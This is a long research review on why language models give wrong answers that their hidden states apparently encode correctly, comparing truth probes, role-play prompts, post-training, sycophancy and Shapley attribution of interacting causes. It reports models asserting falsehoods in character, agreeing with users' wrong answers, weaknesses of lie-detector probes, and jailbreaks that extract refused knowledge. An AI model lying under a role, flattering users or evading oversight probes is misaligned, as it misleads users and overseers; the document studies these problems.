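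Newer models can switch from a right answer to a wrong one when given a role. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models, half given as a normal assistant and half in a role whose beliefs contradict the facts. As an assistant, a model said that the 1969 Moon landing was real. After the one-line instruction "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist", it said that the government had faked the landing. The researchers kept only questions on which all three models switched from right to wrong, so the data show that a role can cause such errors but not how often.

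Imitation can explain the gap only if the hidden states track the truth while the output follows the role. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this with 15 historical roles, including Darwin. They wrote two kinds of statement that are false today. People of the character's time would have believed the first kind, such as that an invisible "aether" carries light waves, and rejected the second. They scaled a truth probe so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

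Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers for each role made it play the roles convincingly, but the probe's score for falsehoods that the character would have believed moved only 0.05 towards true. When challenged, the model stood by these falsehoods in 14.2% of cases, compared with 64.9% for true statements that the character would have accepted. Imitation can contribute to the gap only if it changes what a model says without moving the probe much, and both fine-tuning and prompting alone did this.

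Heavier training had a larger effect. A method meant to instil a character more thoroughly moved the falsehoods 0.124 towards true. Training that made a model broadly misaligned, for instance by teaching it to give bad medical advice, moved statements that denied or excused historical atrocities by 0.28.

Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their truth probe may detect whether a statement is coherent or likely, instead of whether the model treats it as true. The probe could also detect what the character endorses, so they trained another probe to separate statements the character would believe from those it would reject. The two probes' directions were almost exactly at right angles, so the truth probe isn't simply detecting endorsement. It could still be detecting coherence or likelihood, which this check doesn't rule out.

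Von Klinski and colleagues show that the warning applies to many published probes. They put the true answer and the false one after the same role instruction, so that a probe couldn't use the instruction as a clue. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUC of a probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328. In another test, the prompt asked for an answer in square brackets, but only the wrong answer used them. For 7 + 6, for example, the right answer was "(13)" and the wrong one was "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on such items, which suggests that they were detecting whether an answer follows instructions.

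Their own probe did much better. Its training data included questions where the instructions demanded a wrong answer, so it had to learn to distinguish true answers from answers that followed the instructions. When the true and false answers came after the same role instruction, its AUC was 0.976. The hidden states can evidently separate true from false answers even while the model plays a role that denies the facts.

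That separation doesn't always hold. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues replayed scripted conversations to Gemma 3 27B, including one in which an assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. They trained their probe to remain accurate when a prompt tells the model to give the opposite of every real answer. After the chakra conversation, the probe still ranked general science answers correctly, but it ranked wrong answers about chakras above right ones. A story clearly presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect.

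The results may differ because Sturgeon and colleagues read the hidden state at the end of a statement supplied by the user, while Lampinen and colleagues read it at the assistant's own "Yes" or "No", often after several turns. Either way, the probe's ranking isn't a fixed standard. If a role reverses both that ranking and the output, the probe-generation gap disappears, even though imitation still causes the wrong answer.

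What a model says can depend on the source of a claim as well as on the model's role. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), models objected less to false statements attributed to a textbook than to similar ones attributed to a friend. This is weak evidence for imitation of typical writers, because the experiment counted phrases that express disagreement, not correct answers, and because models might also learn to defer to authority in post-training.

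### Misconceptions learned as facts

A model may repeat a myth because it has learned the myth as a fact. In that case, the model doesn't know the truth, and a probe for truth should make the same error. *TruthfulQA* can't distinguish this explanation from imitation, because it measures only outputs.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) casts some doubt on the persona hypothesis's idea that models keep track of which sources are reliable. The paper fine-tuned models on artificial documents that asserted false claims, and the models adopted the claims about as firmly whether or not the documents looked credible. On some tests, they adopted the claims somewhat less firmly when everyday language replaced technical language. So a model might still come to treat a myth as true even if the sources repeating it are poor. However, the training worked best when the documents consistently reinforced the same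 false claim, whereas the web contains popular myths alongside their corrections.

The role-play results are also consistent with this explanation. After fine-tuning, the falsehoods that historical characters would have believed averaged 0.43 on the scale from false to true, a rise of only 0.05. They therefore started at about 0.38, before the model played any role, which is well above ordinary false statements. The model may have partly learned these outdated ideas as facts, or they may just sound plausible.

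Cho's strongest results come from a classifier trained on TruthfulQA, where the labels mark which myths are false. A fairer test would train a probe on ordinary facts and apply it to misconceptions. If the model had learned the myths as facts, this probe would rank them as true.

### Questions chosen to trip models

Lin and colleagues tested their first batch of questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly. This left 437 questions, and they added 380 untested ones. Selecting questions by a model's mistakes can create a gap even without imitation. Suppose the output and the probe are each right on 70% of questions and their errors are independent. If researchers keep only the questions the output gets wrong, the output scores 0% and the probe still scores 70%.

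Selecting questions by GPT-3's mistakes probably has a smaller effect on newer models, because those mistakes are only a rough guide to theirs. But Ashuach and colleagues found that models tend to fail on the same questions, so some of the effect will carry over. Comparing the questions tested on GPT-3 with the untested ones would give a rough check, although Lin and colleagues also wrote the untested questions to elicit errors. Questions chosen without regard to any model's errors would give a better check.

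### Why imitation has no numerical share

Subtraction can't isolate imitation's share of the gap. In Cho's results for Qwen2-7B, the AUC from hidden states exceeds that from P(True) by 0.452 on misconceptions and by an average of 0.012 on the other three sets. The difference of 0.44 combines any effect of imitation with the effect of selecting difficult questions, whatever the classifier learned from TruthfulQA's labels, and any errors that post-training introduced. It also shrinks by about a third if the AUC for P(True) is 0.64 instead of 0.477. Even without these problems, a difference between two AUCs isn't a share of wrong answers.

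Even an exact figure for TruthfulQA would be weak evidence about other questions, because the benchmark wasn't designed to match how often people ask about myths. The obscure facts in *Inside-Out* have few popular wrong answers to copy, so imitation probably explains little of the 40% average gap there, apart from cases like the Volvo B58. The role-play experiments can't supply the missing figure either, because their prompts specify whom the model should imitate, whereas it has to infer an author from an ordinary question.

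Existing comparisons also can't separate the effect of copying web text from the effect of assistant training. In Cho's study, every model under 1 billion parameters is a base model, and every larger one is post-trained. Steering along the learned direction reduced errors in the six post-trained models tested, but this doesn't show which stage of training caused the errors.

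## How much of the gap does post-training create or remove?

To find out which stage of training causes a gap, researchers can compare a base model with the assistant that post-training made from it. The gap is the probe's accuracy minus the model's own accuracy, so post-training can change it by changing either one. If the probe's accuracy rises by 2 points and the model's rises by 10, the gap shrinks by 8 points. The gap also shrinks if only the probe's accuracy falls, so a smaller gap isn't always an improvement.

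### How post-training could move the gap

Post-training could shift the decision threshold. If the examples reward agreement, the YES–NO margin should rise. This would widen the gap in a model that already answers YES too often and narrow it in one that answers NO too often.

Developers also teach assistants to refuse some requests, and rewarding answers that people like can teach a model to agree with the user. Both behaviors should widen the gap, because the model stops giving an answer that its hidden states may still contain.

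Post-training should narrow the gap when it gives a model better access to facts it already stores. Ma and Hewitt's reward training, which raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on TriviaQA, probably worked this way. The model presumably already had most of the facts it needed for the higher score, so a probe's accuracy would have had less room to rise than the output's, although nobody ran a probe.

Post-training also changes which prompt formats a model handles well. A base model given a question may continue with another question, as in an exam paper, so training it to answer should narrow the gap. The resulting assistant may do worse at completing a bare sentence, which would widen the gap on tests that use sentence completion.

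### Gaps that base models already have

Villuri and colleagues ran their YES/NO logic test on the base versions of two Qwen3 models. In the 0.6-billion-parameter base model, the margin averaged 2.6 standard deviations above the threshold. The model answered YES almost every time, so post-training didn't create the lean towards YES. The margin still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.91.

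The offset was larger in the post-trained version, at 4.6 standard deviations, but the increase could hardly have lowered accuracy. If the margins follow a bell curve, an offset of 2.6 leaves only about one answer in 200 below the threshold, so accuracy was already close to 50%.

The 4-billion-parameter base model had almost no offset (−0.2 standard deviations) and was right on 91.4% of trials, compared with 92.3% for its post-trained version in the forced-choice test. Villuri and colleagues conclude that the lean comes from pretraining in small models and disappears with scale. Their conclusion is plausible but rests on two base models from one family.

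Yan and colleagues found the same pattern on their three-answer logic puzzles. These are the accuracies on the reworded puzzles, with the last column calculated from the others:

| Qwen3.5 model | Probe | Label scores | Full string score | Probe's lead over the string score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B base | 75.1% | 34.7% | 33.3% | 41.8 points |
| 4B post-trained | 77.4% | 56.1% | 33.3% | 44.1 points |
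| 9B base | 87.3% | 60.7% | 36.1% | 51.2 points |
| 9B post-trained | 83.0% | 57.4% | 33.3% | 49.7 points |

Post-training widened the probe's lead by 2.3 points in one model and narrowed it by 1.5 in the other, so nearly all of this gap existed before post-training. The fixed correction to the string scores worked about equally well on both versions of the larger model, raising the base version to 58.6% and the post-trained version to 60.2%.

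Yan and colleagues suggest that post-training amplifies a preference for "unknown" that the model acquires in pretraining, but their results show only a slight increase. The 9-billion-parameter base model chose "unknown" for 97.2% of the reworded puzzles, and the post-trained version did so for 99.9%.

Both experiments could barely have detected further harm from post-training, because the small Qwen3 model and all the Qwen3.5 string scores were already at or near chance before it. The label scores had more room to change. Post-training raised them by 21.4 points in the 4-billion-parameter model and lowered them by 3.3 points in the larger one. In the smaller model, then, post-training made much more of the answer available through the unembedding, but the model lost that gain when it scored the whole string.

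### Grammar in 101 languages

In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) made a wider comparison, testing base and post-trained models from six families on 121,305 sentence pairs in 101 languages. One sentence in each pair has a grammatical error, as in "Many details remain/remains to be worked out". The direct test checks whether the model gives the correct sentence the higher probability. The explicit test shows the model both sentences and asks which one is correct. Chen and Jumelet call the difference in accuracy between the two tests the inarticulate gap.

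Neither test uses a probe, so this gap is between two kinds of output. It is more like the gap between a model's margin and its stated answer than the one between its hidden states and its answer.

In the seven languages with the most web text, the gap for the Gemma 3 base models was 0.473 at 1 billion parameters and 0.070 at 27 billion. After post-training, it fell to 0.228 and 0.038, respectively. Across languages and model families, larger gaps in base models tended to go with larger gaps after post-training, with a rank correlation of 0.603. Chen and Jumelet take this as a sign that the problem starts in pretraining.

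The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that has barely learned a language will score near chance on both tests, before and after post-training, so its gap will be small each time, and such languages alone would produce some correlation. The correlation also reflects only which languages have larger gaps, so post-training could still widen or narrow the gap in all of them.

The sizes did change, and not in one direction. These are averages over all 101 languages, with the gaps calculated from the accuracies:

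| Model | Direct test | Explicit test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, base | 77.3% | 49.6% | 27.8 points |
| Gemma 3 1B, post-trained | 68.0% | 54.7% | 13.3 points |
| Gemma 3 27B, base | 84.2% | 73.2% | 11.0 points |
| Gemma 3 27B, post-trained | 79.5% | 74.0% | 5.4 points |
| Qwen 3 8B, base | 72.2% | 70.2% | 2.0 points |
| Qwen 3 8B, post-trained | 78.2% | 50.7% | 27.5 points |

Post-training halved the gap in both Gemma models, mostly because they got worse on the direct test. In the smaller model, the direct score fell by 9.4 points and the explicit score rose by 5.1, so the fall accounted for about two thirds of the narrowing. In the larger model, it accounted for about 85%.

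In Qwen 3 8B, post-training opened a gap of 27.5 points, mainly because the explicit score dropped to chance. The base version's tiny gap is partly misleading, because its direct score is unusually low for a model of its size. That score rose to 81.9% when Chen and Jumelet put a sentence naming the language before each pair.

Some of the drops in the direct score may not be real losses of knowledge. Chen and Jumelet gave the base models plain sentences but gave the post-trained models the same sentences inside a chat message. In Gemma 4 31B, 14.5% of the pairs went from right to wrong after post-training, and 2.9% went from wrong to right. The pairs that went wrong tended to be closer calls for the base model, and the change of format could flip these as easily as a change in the model's weights.

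### What changes inside the model

If post-training did not change the hidden states, the probe's accuracy would stay the same and any change in the gap would come from the output. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested something close to this on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They compared each base model with its final post-trained version and with an intermediate version whose only post-training was on example answers.

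To see where a model stores facts, one study used pairs of true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". It copied hidden states from the true statement into the false one, one layer and position at a time, and measured how far each copy pushed the answer towards TRUE. For the Llama models, the resulting maps for the base and post-trained versions correlated at about 0.98 or higher. The study had set the weaker half of the range to zero, so this figure covers only the locations with strong effects.

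Copying hidden states from the base model into the post-trained one nearly always worked, while copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training seems to keep the old way of representing a fact and add new ones that the base model can't use.

A truth direction can be computed as the difference between the average hidden states of true and false statements, then used as a probe. On six sets of statements, a probe computed this way from the Llama base model classified the post-trained model's hidden states about as well as the post-trained model's own probe did, with differences between −2.3 and +3.8 points. The base model's direction was also about as effective for steering as the post-trained model's.

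A probe's accuracy can change even when its direction stays stable. On statements about cities, the base model's probe was right 81.1% of the time on the base model's hidden states and 95.9% on the post-trained model's. The true and false statements had moved further apart along the same direction. This would widen the gap unless the output's accuracy improved as much. Du and colleagues didn't measure how the gap changed.

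Post-training changed refusal much more. Steering the post-trained Llama model by removing its own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's refusal direction cut them only to 95%. The base model already refused 21% of the harmful requests, so post-training strengthened and redirected a weak existing tendency.

Post-training widens the gap most clearly through refusal, because the model withholds an answer without necessarily losing it. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes can read information that post-trained models refuse to state but reveal under jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around refusals. Probes trained on the base versions of two Gemma 2 models and Yi-6B also worked on the post-trained versions, which suggests that much of this information was there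 before post-training. But refusal can't explain wrong answers to questions the model does answer, such as "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?"

### Agreeing with the user

Post-training also strengthens the parts of a model that respond to a user's opinion. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four-option science questions with and without a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. The study kept the questions that a model answered correctly without the opinion but incorrectly with it. For about a third of the questions that the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B otherwise answered reliably, at least one wrong opinion could make it answer incorrectly.

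The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible, among the 1,024 that make up the model's attention layers. They measured a head's contribution to the wrong answer by replacing its output with its output on the version of the prompt without the opinion. Some of the important heads were in the later layers and retrieved the answer whether or not the prompt contained an opinion. Others were in earlier layers and mattered only when the prompt contained one.

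The ten strongest late heads had nearly the same average effect in the base model (0.117) and the post-trained model (0.118), on a scale where 1 fully restores the original answer. For the ten strongest early heads, the average rose from 0.051 to 0.116. Seven of the post-trained model's ten were also among the strongest in the base model, so post-training amplified an existing mechanism.

The doubling is probably an overestimate because the team picked the ten early heads by their strength in the post-trained model, which favours heads that happened to be strong there. Across all the early heads, the fitted slope between the two versions was 1.33, which suggests a smaller increase.

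These results don't establish a probe-generation gap either. Replacing the outputs of four early heads cut the share of wrong answers that agreed with the user from 100% to 13.5%, so the model can still reach the right answer when the opinion signal is missing. But when Chen and colleagues trained probes on the late heads, the probes read out the user's wrong answer with high accuracy, so a probe placed there would match the model's output. The questions in *Inside-Out* contain no opinions, so agreement with the user can't explain any of the gap there.

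### Facts, and the format confound

Studies that directly test factual answers disagree about whether post-training helps. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) asked models for numerical facts such as areas, using several phrasings and 8 to 12 sampled answers for each. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.880 as a base model completing a sentence and 0.59 as a post-trained model. The study also gave the post-trained model the completion prompt to check whether the prompt was responsible. The base version did at least as well in all eight tests on two numerical relations.

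*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite on a benchmark of statistical knowledge about real populations. In every pair of models, including Gemma 3 27B, the post-trained version matched or beat the base version. All the models scored poorly, though, so there was little knowledge for either version to show. Neither comparison includes a probe, and their results could differ because of the questions, the prompts or both.

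Prompt format complicates every comparison between a base model and the assistant trained from it. Developers train the assistant on chats with special markers showing where the user's message ends and the reply begins. A base model hasn't learned to treat those markers as a cue to answer, so researchers usually give it a sentence to complete instead. The two models then differ in both training and prompt, and because of this format confound, a simple comparison of scores mixes the two effects.

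The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model shows how much the choice can matter. Villuri and colleagues tested the post-trained version on both kinds of prompt:

| Version | Prompt | Margin AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Base | completion | 0.91 |
| Post-trained | completion | 0.60 |
| Post-trained | chat | 0.887 |

Post-training seems to remove most of the model's ability to rank conclusions when both versions get the same prompt, but it changes almost nothing when each version gets its usual prompt. The first comparison puts the post-trained version at a disadvantage, and the second can't separate the effect of training from that of format, so Villuri and colleagues leave open whether post-training made the lean towards YES worse. The 4-billion-parameter model had an AUC of about 0.98 on either prompt, so the confound may be less serious in larger models.

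Giving the base and post-trained models the same prompt takes more than deleting the chat markers. Chen, Ying and colleagues could not use "I believe the answer is (B)" with the base model, which has not learned that "I" means the user. They replaced it with "The answer is (B)" and reran the post-trained model with the new wording. The wording then matched, but the post-trained model's prompt was still in chat format.

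A properly matched comparison would test the base and post-trained models on both kinds of prompt, using the same questions, with worked examples to show the base model what kind of answer to give. Each of the four combinations would need its own probe and fitted threshold, and researchers would need to use the same labelled examples for the output scores as for the probe. They would also need to score free-form and forced-choice answers separately.

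Even that would show only what one developer's post-training did to one model. Chen and Jumelet found that the loss on their direct test varied widely between families whose base models were about equally accurate, but they couldn't say why because the developers haven't disclosed their procedures. They suggest applying different post-training recipes to the same base model. Researchers could then save a version after each stage, as Du and colleagues did, and see whether the gap changes during training on example answers or during later training on rewards.

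## How can a gap be divided among causes that interact?

Percentages from experiments on single causes can't be treated as shares of one whole. A new threshold recovered 78% of the gap between the probe and the output on Qwen3-0.6B's logic test. In *Inside-Out*, supplying the right answer produced 77% of the extra correct answers. Changes to the wording, instructions or decoding settings repaired 62% of the wrong answers that Kim and colleagues collected. These figures add up to 217%, and they are percentages of a gap, a gain and a set of errors, taken from different models and questions.

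Using the same model and questions throughout would not fix this, because one wrong answer can have several causes. Epidemiologists have long had the same problem. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, use hypothetical yearly rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people. The rate is 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for those who only drink, 4 for those who only smoke, and 12 for those who do both. If the people in the last group had not smoked, their rate would have been 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of their 12 cases, or 75%. If they had not drunk, it would have been 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67%. The two shares add up to 142% because the cases that needed both causes are counted in both shares.

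With more causes, the sum of their shares has no upper limit, so we also can't find one cause's share by subtracting the others from 100%. Rothman and Greenland describe an argument over a 1970s estimate that exposures at work caused as much as 40% of cancer. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet and alcohol and replied that much less than 40% was left, which follows only if every case has a single cause. Likewise, if a threshold accounts for 78% of a gap, recall failure can still account for more than 22%.

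The share credited to a cause also depends on which causes vary in the data. In some fowl, yellow shanks require both certain genes and yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will see yellow shanks in only one and attribute them to genes. A farmer who keeps only that strain and feeds some of the birds white corn will attribute them to diet. A set of questions can mislead researchers in the same way. Nearly every TruthfulQA question has a popular wrong answer, so comparing its questions shows little about the effect of imitation. In a set where only some questions have a popular wrong answer, imitation might look like the main cause.

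### A gap of 30 points

Suppose a model answers 40% of a set of questions correctly and a probe identifies the right answer for 70%. A fix at the output step, such as a new threshold, raises the model to 52%. A recall aid, such as thinking, raises it to 55%. Using both raises it to 58%. The separate gains of 12 and 15 points add up to 27, but the combined gain is only 18.

The shortfall is the interaction. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, define it for trials that test two treatments at once, where *p*₁₁ is the success rate with both, *p*₁₀ and *p*₀₁ are the rates with one each, and *p*₀₀ is the rate with neither:

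*p*₁₁ − *p*₁₀ − *p*₀₁ + *p*₀₀ = 58 − 52 − 55 + 40 = −9 points

Because of the interaction, each fix's share depends on the order in which researchers add them:

| Order | Output fix | Recall aid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output fix first | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Recall aid first | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| Average of the two orders | 7.5 | 10.5 | 18 |

Neither order is wrong. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) deals with the same problem in bank forecasting, where analysts want to know which inputs made one forecast differ from another. Each order divides the whole difference among the inputs, but the shares depend on the order. The paper therefore averages each input's share over all possible orders, which gives the Shapley value from game theory.

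Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, list four properties that only this rule has together: the shares add up to the total, the order of the factors doesn't matter, a factor that never changes the result gets nothing, and the shares scale with the outcome and add up across combinations of outcomes. When two factors interact, each gets half of the interaction. Here that lowers each fix's separate gain by 4.5 points, giving shares of 12 − 4.5 = 7.5 and 15 − 4.5 = 10.5.

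For *n* causes, the share of cause *j* is

Σ [*k*! (*n* − *k* − 1)! / *n*!] × [*f*(*S* with *j*) − *f*(*S*)],

where *S* runs over every set of the other causes, *k* is the number of causes in *S*, and *f* is the model's score with those fixes in place. With four causes there are 24 possible orders. The gain from adding a cause counts for 1/4 when it comes first or last, and each of the six gains in between counts for 1/12. The formula therefore needs the model's score for all 16 combinations of the four fixes, and four experiments on single causes supply only five of them, counting the starting point.

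The equal division is a convention, and nothing in the invented results shows that the output fix deserves exactly half of the shared points. Shares also depend on the starting point, so starting from a better prompt that scored 50% would give different ones. If a fix lowers the model's score in some combinations, its share can be negative, and Audoly and colleagues warn that it is then misleading to read the shares as proportions.

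In the example, the output fix accounts for 25% of the 30-point gap and the recall aid for 35%, which leaves 12 points, or 40%, unexplained. This remainder isn't evidence of a third cause, because a recall aid may bring back only some of the stored facts, and labelled examples may account for part of the probe's lead. The 18 points credited to the two fixes may also be an overestimate. Thinking could produce right answers to questions that the probe got wrong, which would raise the model's score without showing that the model had left stored knowledge unstated. Researchers need to count how many of the repaired answers the probe had already identified.

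### Points and log-odds

Whether two fixes interact depends on the scale used to measure their effects. Suppose a model answers 50% of questions correctly, either of two fixes alone raises this to 80%, and both together raise it to 94.1%. In percentage points, the interaction is 94.1 − 80 − 80 + 50 = −15.9, so the fixes together gain much less than the sum of their separate gains. But the odds of a right answer are 1 to 1 at first, 4 to 1 with either fix, and 16 to 1 with both. Each fix multiplies the odds by 4 whether or not the other is present, so the interaction is zero in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds).

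Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a fix applied to a model that is already right 80% of the time can add at most 20 points. Walter and Belo point out that if two treatments don't interact on one scale, they will interact on another. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* makes the same point about people's judgements of statements, where two influences can add up exactly on an unbounded scale and still interact on the probability scale.

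Log-odds are a natural scale for a language model that chooses between two answers, because they equal the logit margin between the answers. Suppose a model prefers a wrong answer by a margin of 4, and each of two changes reduces the margin by 2.5. Either change alone leaves the margin at 1.5, so greedy decoding still gives the wrong answer. Both together bring it to −1, so the model answers correctly. The effects add exactly on the margin, but a researcher who counted right answers would conclude that neither change helps alone. This could easily happen with a model like Qwen3-0.6B, whose logic answers were all far above the threshold.

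In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) found that the effects of small changes to a prompt nearly add up in log-odds. They put irrelevant text, such as a list of animals, before questions such as whether the model preferred the number 5 or 7. In their most thorough test, they chose between two animals for each of ten positions in the list and ran all 1,024 combinations on Qwen2.5-7B. The separate effects of the ten choices explained 87.3% of the variance in the log-odds of answering 5, and adding interactions between pairs raised this to 96.8%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the separate effects and pairwise interactions together explained 95.2%.

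Those cues were all of one kind. Across 16 models and 12 combinations of text and question, a purely additive formula typically explained about 75% of the variance, but in some cases as little as 30%, so researchers can't assume that effects add up even for rewordings and typing errors. They have even less reason to assume it for thinking and a new threshold, which differ far more from each other than two animal names do.

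The interaction in the 30-point example remains in log-odds. The output fix multiplies the odds by 1.63 and the recall aid by 1.83, so without an interaction the two together would give 66.5% instead of 58%. Some other scale would remove the interaction. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2012) restate an old result in psychology that stretching or squeezing the scale can undo any interaction unless the effects cross over. In a crossover, a change that helps in one condition harms in another, and rescaling can't reverse the direction of an effect.

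An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, found such a reversal. They put about 30,000 multiple-choice questions to six models in 32 versions, which combined a system instruction stressing either truth or pleasing the user with four kinds of pressure from the user. One kind told the model to accept the user's account of reality. On average, this pressure hardly changed how often Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in to a wrong answer the user suggested. But the fitted coefficients imply that it multiplied the odds of giving in by about 3.6 under the truth instruction and by about 0.4 under the instruction about pleasing the user. In Qwen3-32B, the effects on giving in were nearly additive in log-odds.

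Researchers should report the effect of a fix in both percentage points and log-odds. Percentage points measure how many wrong answers the fix corrects. Log-odds are a better guide to whether two fixes interfere with each other inside the model, or act independently and only seem to interfere because accuracy is close to its limit.

### Redundant, reinforcing and sequential causes

Even when an interaction is real on every reasonable scale, Shapley shares can hide what kind it is. These invented gains, in points, all come to 18 when both fixes are in place:

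| Relation between the causes | Output fix alone | Recall aid alone | Both | Interaction | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 18 | 18 | 18 | −18 | 9 and 9 |
| Reinforcing | 0 | 0 | 18 | +18 | 9 and 9 |
| Sequential | 0 | 6 | 18 | +12 | 6 and 12 |

Redundant fixes repair the same answers, so either one is enough. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) shows that when analysts add such factors one at a time, whichever comes first gets all the credit and the other gets none. With reinforcing causes, each fix is useless without the other. The Shapley shares are 9 and 9 in both cases, even though a developer needs only one fix in the first case and both in the second.

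Causes are sequential when one acts on what the other passes along. For example, a model has to recall a fact before a misplaced threshold can spoil the answer. In the table, the output fix does nothing alone because the right answer hasn't reached the output. The recall aid brings back the facts, but the threshold still spoils most of the answers unless the output fix is added. The sums alone can't distinguish sequential causes from ones that reinforce each other in some other way. Intermediate measurements can distinguish them, because if the causes are sequential, the recall aid should raise the probe's accuracy and the margin's AUC even where the answers don't improve.

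Post-training can change the other three causes, so giving it a Shapley share alongside them would split the credit for the same wrong answers between a cause and its effects. It makes more sense to estimate the other three causes' shares separately in a base model and its post-trained version, and compare them.

Averages can also conceal which questions a fix repaired. Take 100 questions and the original figures of 12, 15 and 18 points. The −9 could arise in at least two ways:

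| | Overlapping causes | Interfering fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that only the output fix repairs | 3 | 12 |
| Questions that only the recall aid repairs | 6 | 15 |
| Questions that either one repairs | 9 | 0 |
| Right answers lost when both are in place | 0 | 9 |
| Net gain with both | 18 | 18 |

In the first column, either fix alone can correct the same nine errors. In the second, no error has two possible remedies, and the two fixes disrupt each other when combined. The averages are identical, but only the first column shows overlapping causes. The Shapley shares are easy to interpret there, since the output fix gets its own 3 questions plus half of the shared 9, and the recall aid gets its own 6 plus the other half. Recording the answer to each question under every combination of fixes distinguishes the two cases.

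Effects in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) separately varied the language in which models read a moral dilemma and the language in which they reasoned, using English and Chinese for each. The language of the dilemma had almost no average effect on how harsh the verdicts were, because some models became harsher when the dilemma was in Chinese and others became more lenient. Similarly, a fix that corrects 20 answers and spoils 20 others would show no average effect.

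### A test with 16 combinations

An experiment that measures all of this would test every combination of four changes, each switched on or off, with the same questions in all 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 cells. Running it on both a base model and its post-trained counterpart would show how post-training affects the pattern and bring the total to 32 cells.

| Change | Off | On | Cause it should act on | Check |
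|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rule | Greedy choice | Fixed correction to the answer scores | Loss at the output step | The hidden states for the same text and the margin's AUC stay the same |
| Steering | Random direction of the same size | Truth direction | A signal for the right answer that later layers don't use | The margin moves towards the right answer more than under random steering, and unrelated text stays fluent |
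| Author framing | Neutral sentence | Sentence that implies a careful expert | Imitation | Popular misconceptions improve, and matched questions without a popular wrong answer don't |
| Thinking | One filler sentence | Free thinking | Recall failure | Facts that the model can complete in a passage improve, and facts that it can't complete don't |
| Checkpoint | Base model | Post-trained model | Post-training | Both follow the same plain-text prompt and give answers in the required format |

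The fixed correction makes sense only when every question has the same possible answers, so the experiment needs two forms of each question. In one, the model judges a supplied answer as right or wrong, as the probe does. In the other, it writes its own answer, and the new decoding rule samples many answers and takes the most probable complete one. The two forms need separate analyses because supplying the answer removes much of the recall problem. In both, the new decoding rule should apply only to the final answer, because applying it to the thinking text would also change the text the model uses to reach that answer.

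Steering experiments need a random direction as a control because pushing hidden states in any direction can change a model's behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering an OLMo model along a random direction lowered the measured behaviour by 6.6 points at one strength and 7.8 points at double that strength, compared with no steering. The direction under study moved the behaviour by 18 to 34 points relative to the random one. An effect of only about 7 points relative to no steering could have come entirely from disrupting the hidden states.

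One random direction isn't enough as a control, as *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* acknowledges, because another might have a different effect. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses 20 for each comparison and matches them to the steering direction in three ways. Some are the same size as the steering direction. Others come from running the same extraction procedure on examples with shuffled labels. The strictest disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the steering direction does. Across 109 steering settings, the real directions produced a mean gain of 0.124 in the target behaviour, while all three kinds of control produced gains close to zero. Such a result shows that a direction is specific to a behaviour, even if the model doesn't use that direction without steering.

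The strength of the steering also matters. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) rescales its steering vector to the size of the natural difference between the hidden states for a correct and a scrambled prompt. A truth direction that works only at many times its natural size would be weak evidence about why the unsteered model answers wrongly. Because the "off" setting is itself a form of steering, the 16 cells don't include the model as people normally use it. One extra run with no steering, no added sentence and greedy decoding would show the original gap.

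The experiment needs several wordings of both the neutral and the expert author framing. Boix-Adsera and Tessler kept lists of ten animals fixed and rewrote the sentence around them in 15 other ways. Each new sentence shifted the log-odds of the answer by its own constant, while the effects of the animals hardly changed. With only one sentence for each framing, researchers could mistake an effect of the wording for an effect of the implied author. They should also count evasive answers separately, since GPT-3 gave more of them under prompts framed this way.

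The "off" setting for thinking is the single filler sentence that Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues used as a control, which keeps the mode the same. Base models have no thinking mode, so they would need worked examples in which reasoning comes before the answer. If thinking helped the base model less, it might only be because the model hadn't learned to use the format.

The checks matter because no change acts on one cause alone. The framing sentence may also aid recall, and thinking may also lead the model to reconsider a popular myth. Steering towards truth could both strengthen a signal that later layers ignore and counteract imitation. If thinking improves answers about facts that the model never stored, for example, researchers can report the improvement as an effect of thinking, but not as the share of the gap due to recall failure.

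### Refitting the probe in each cell

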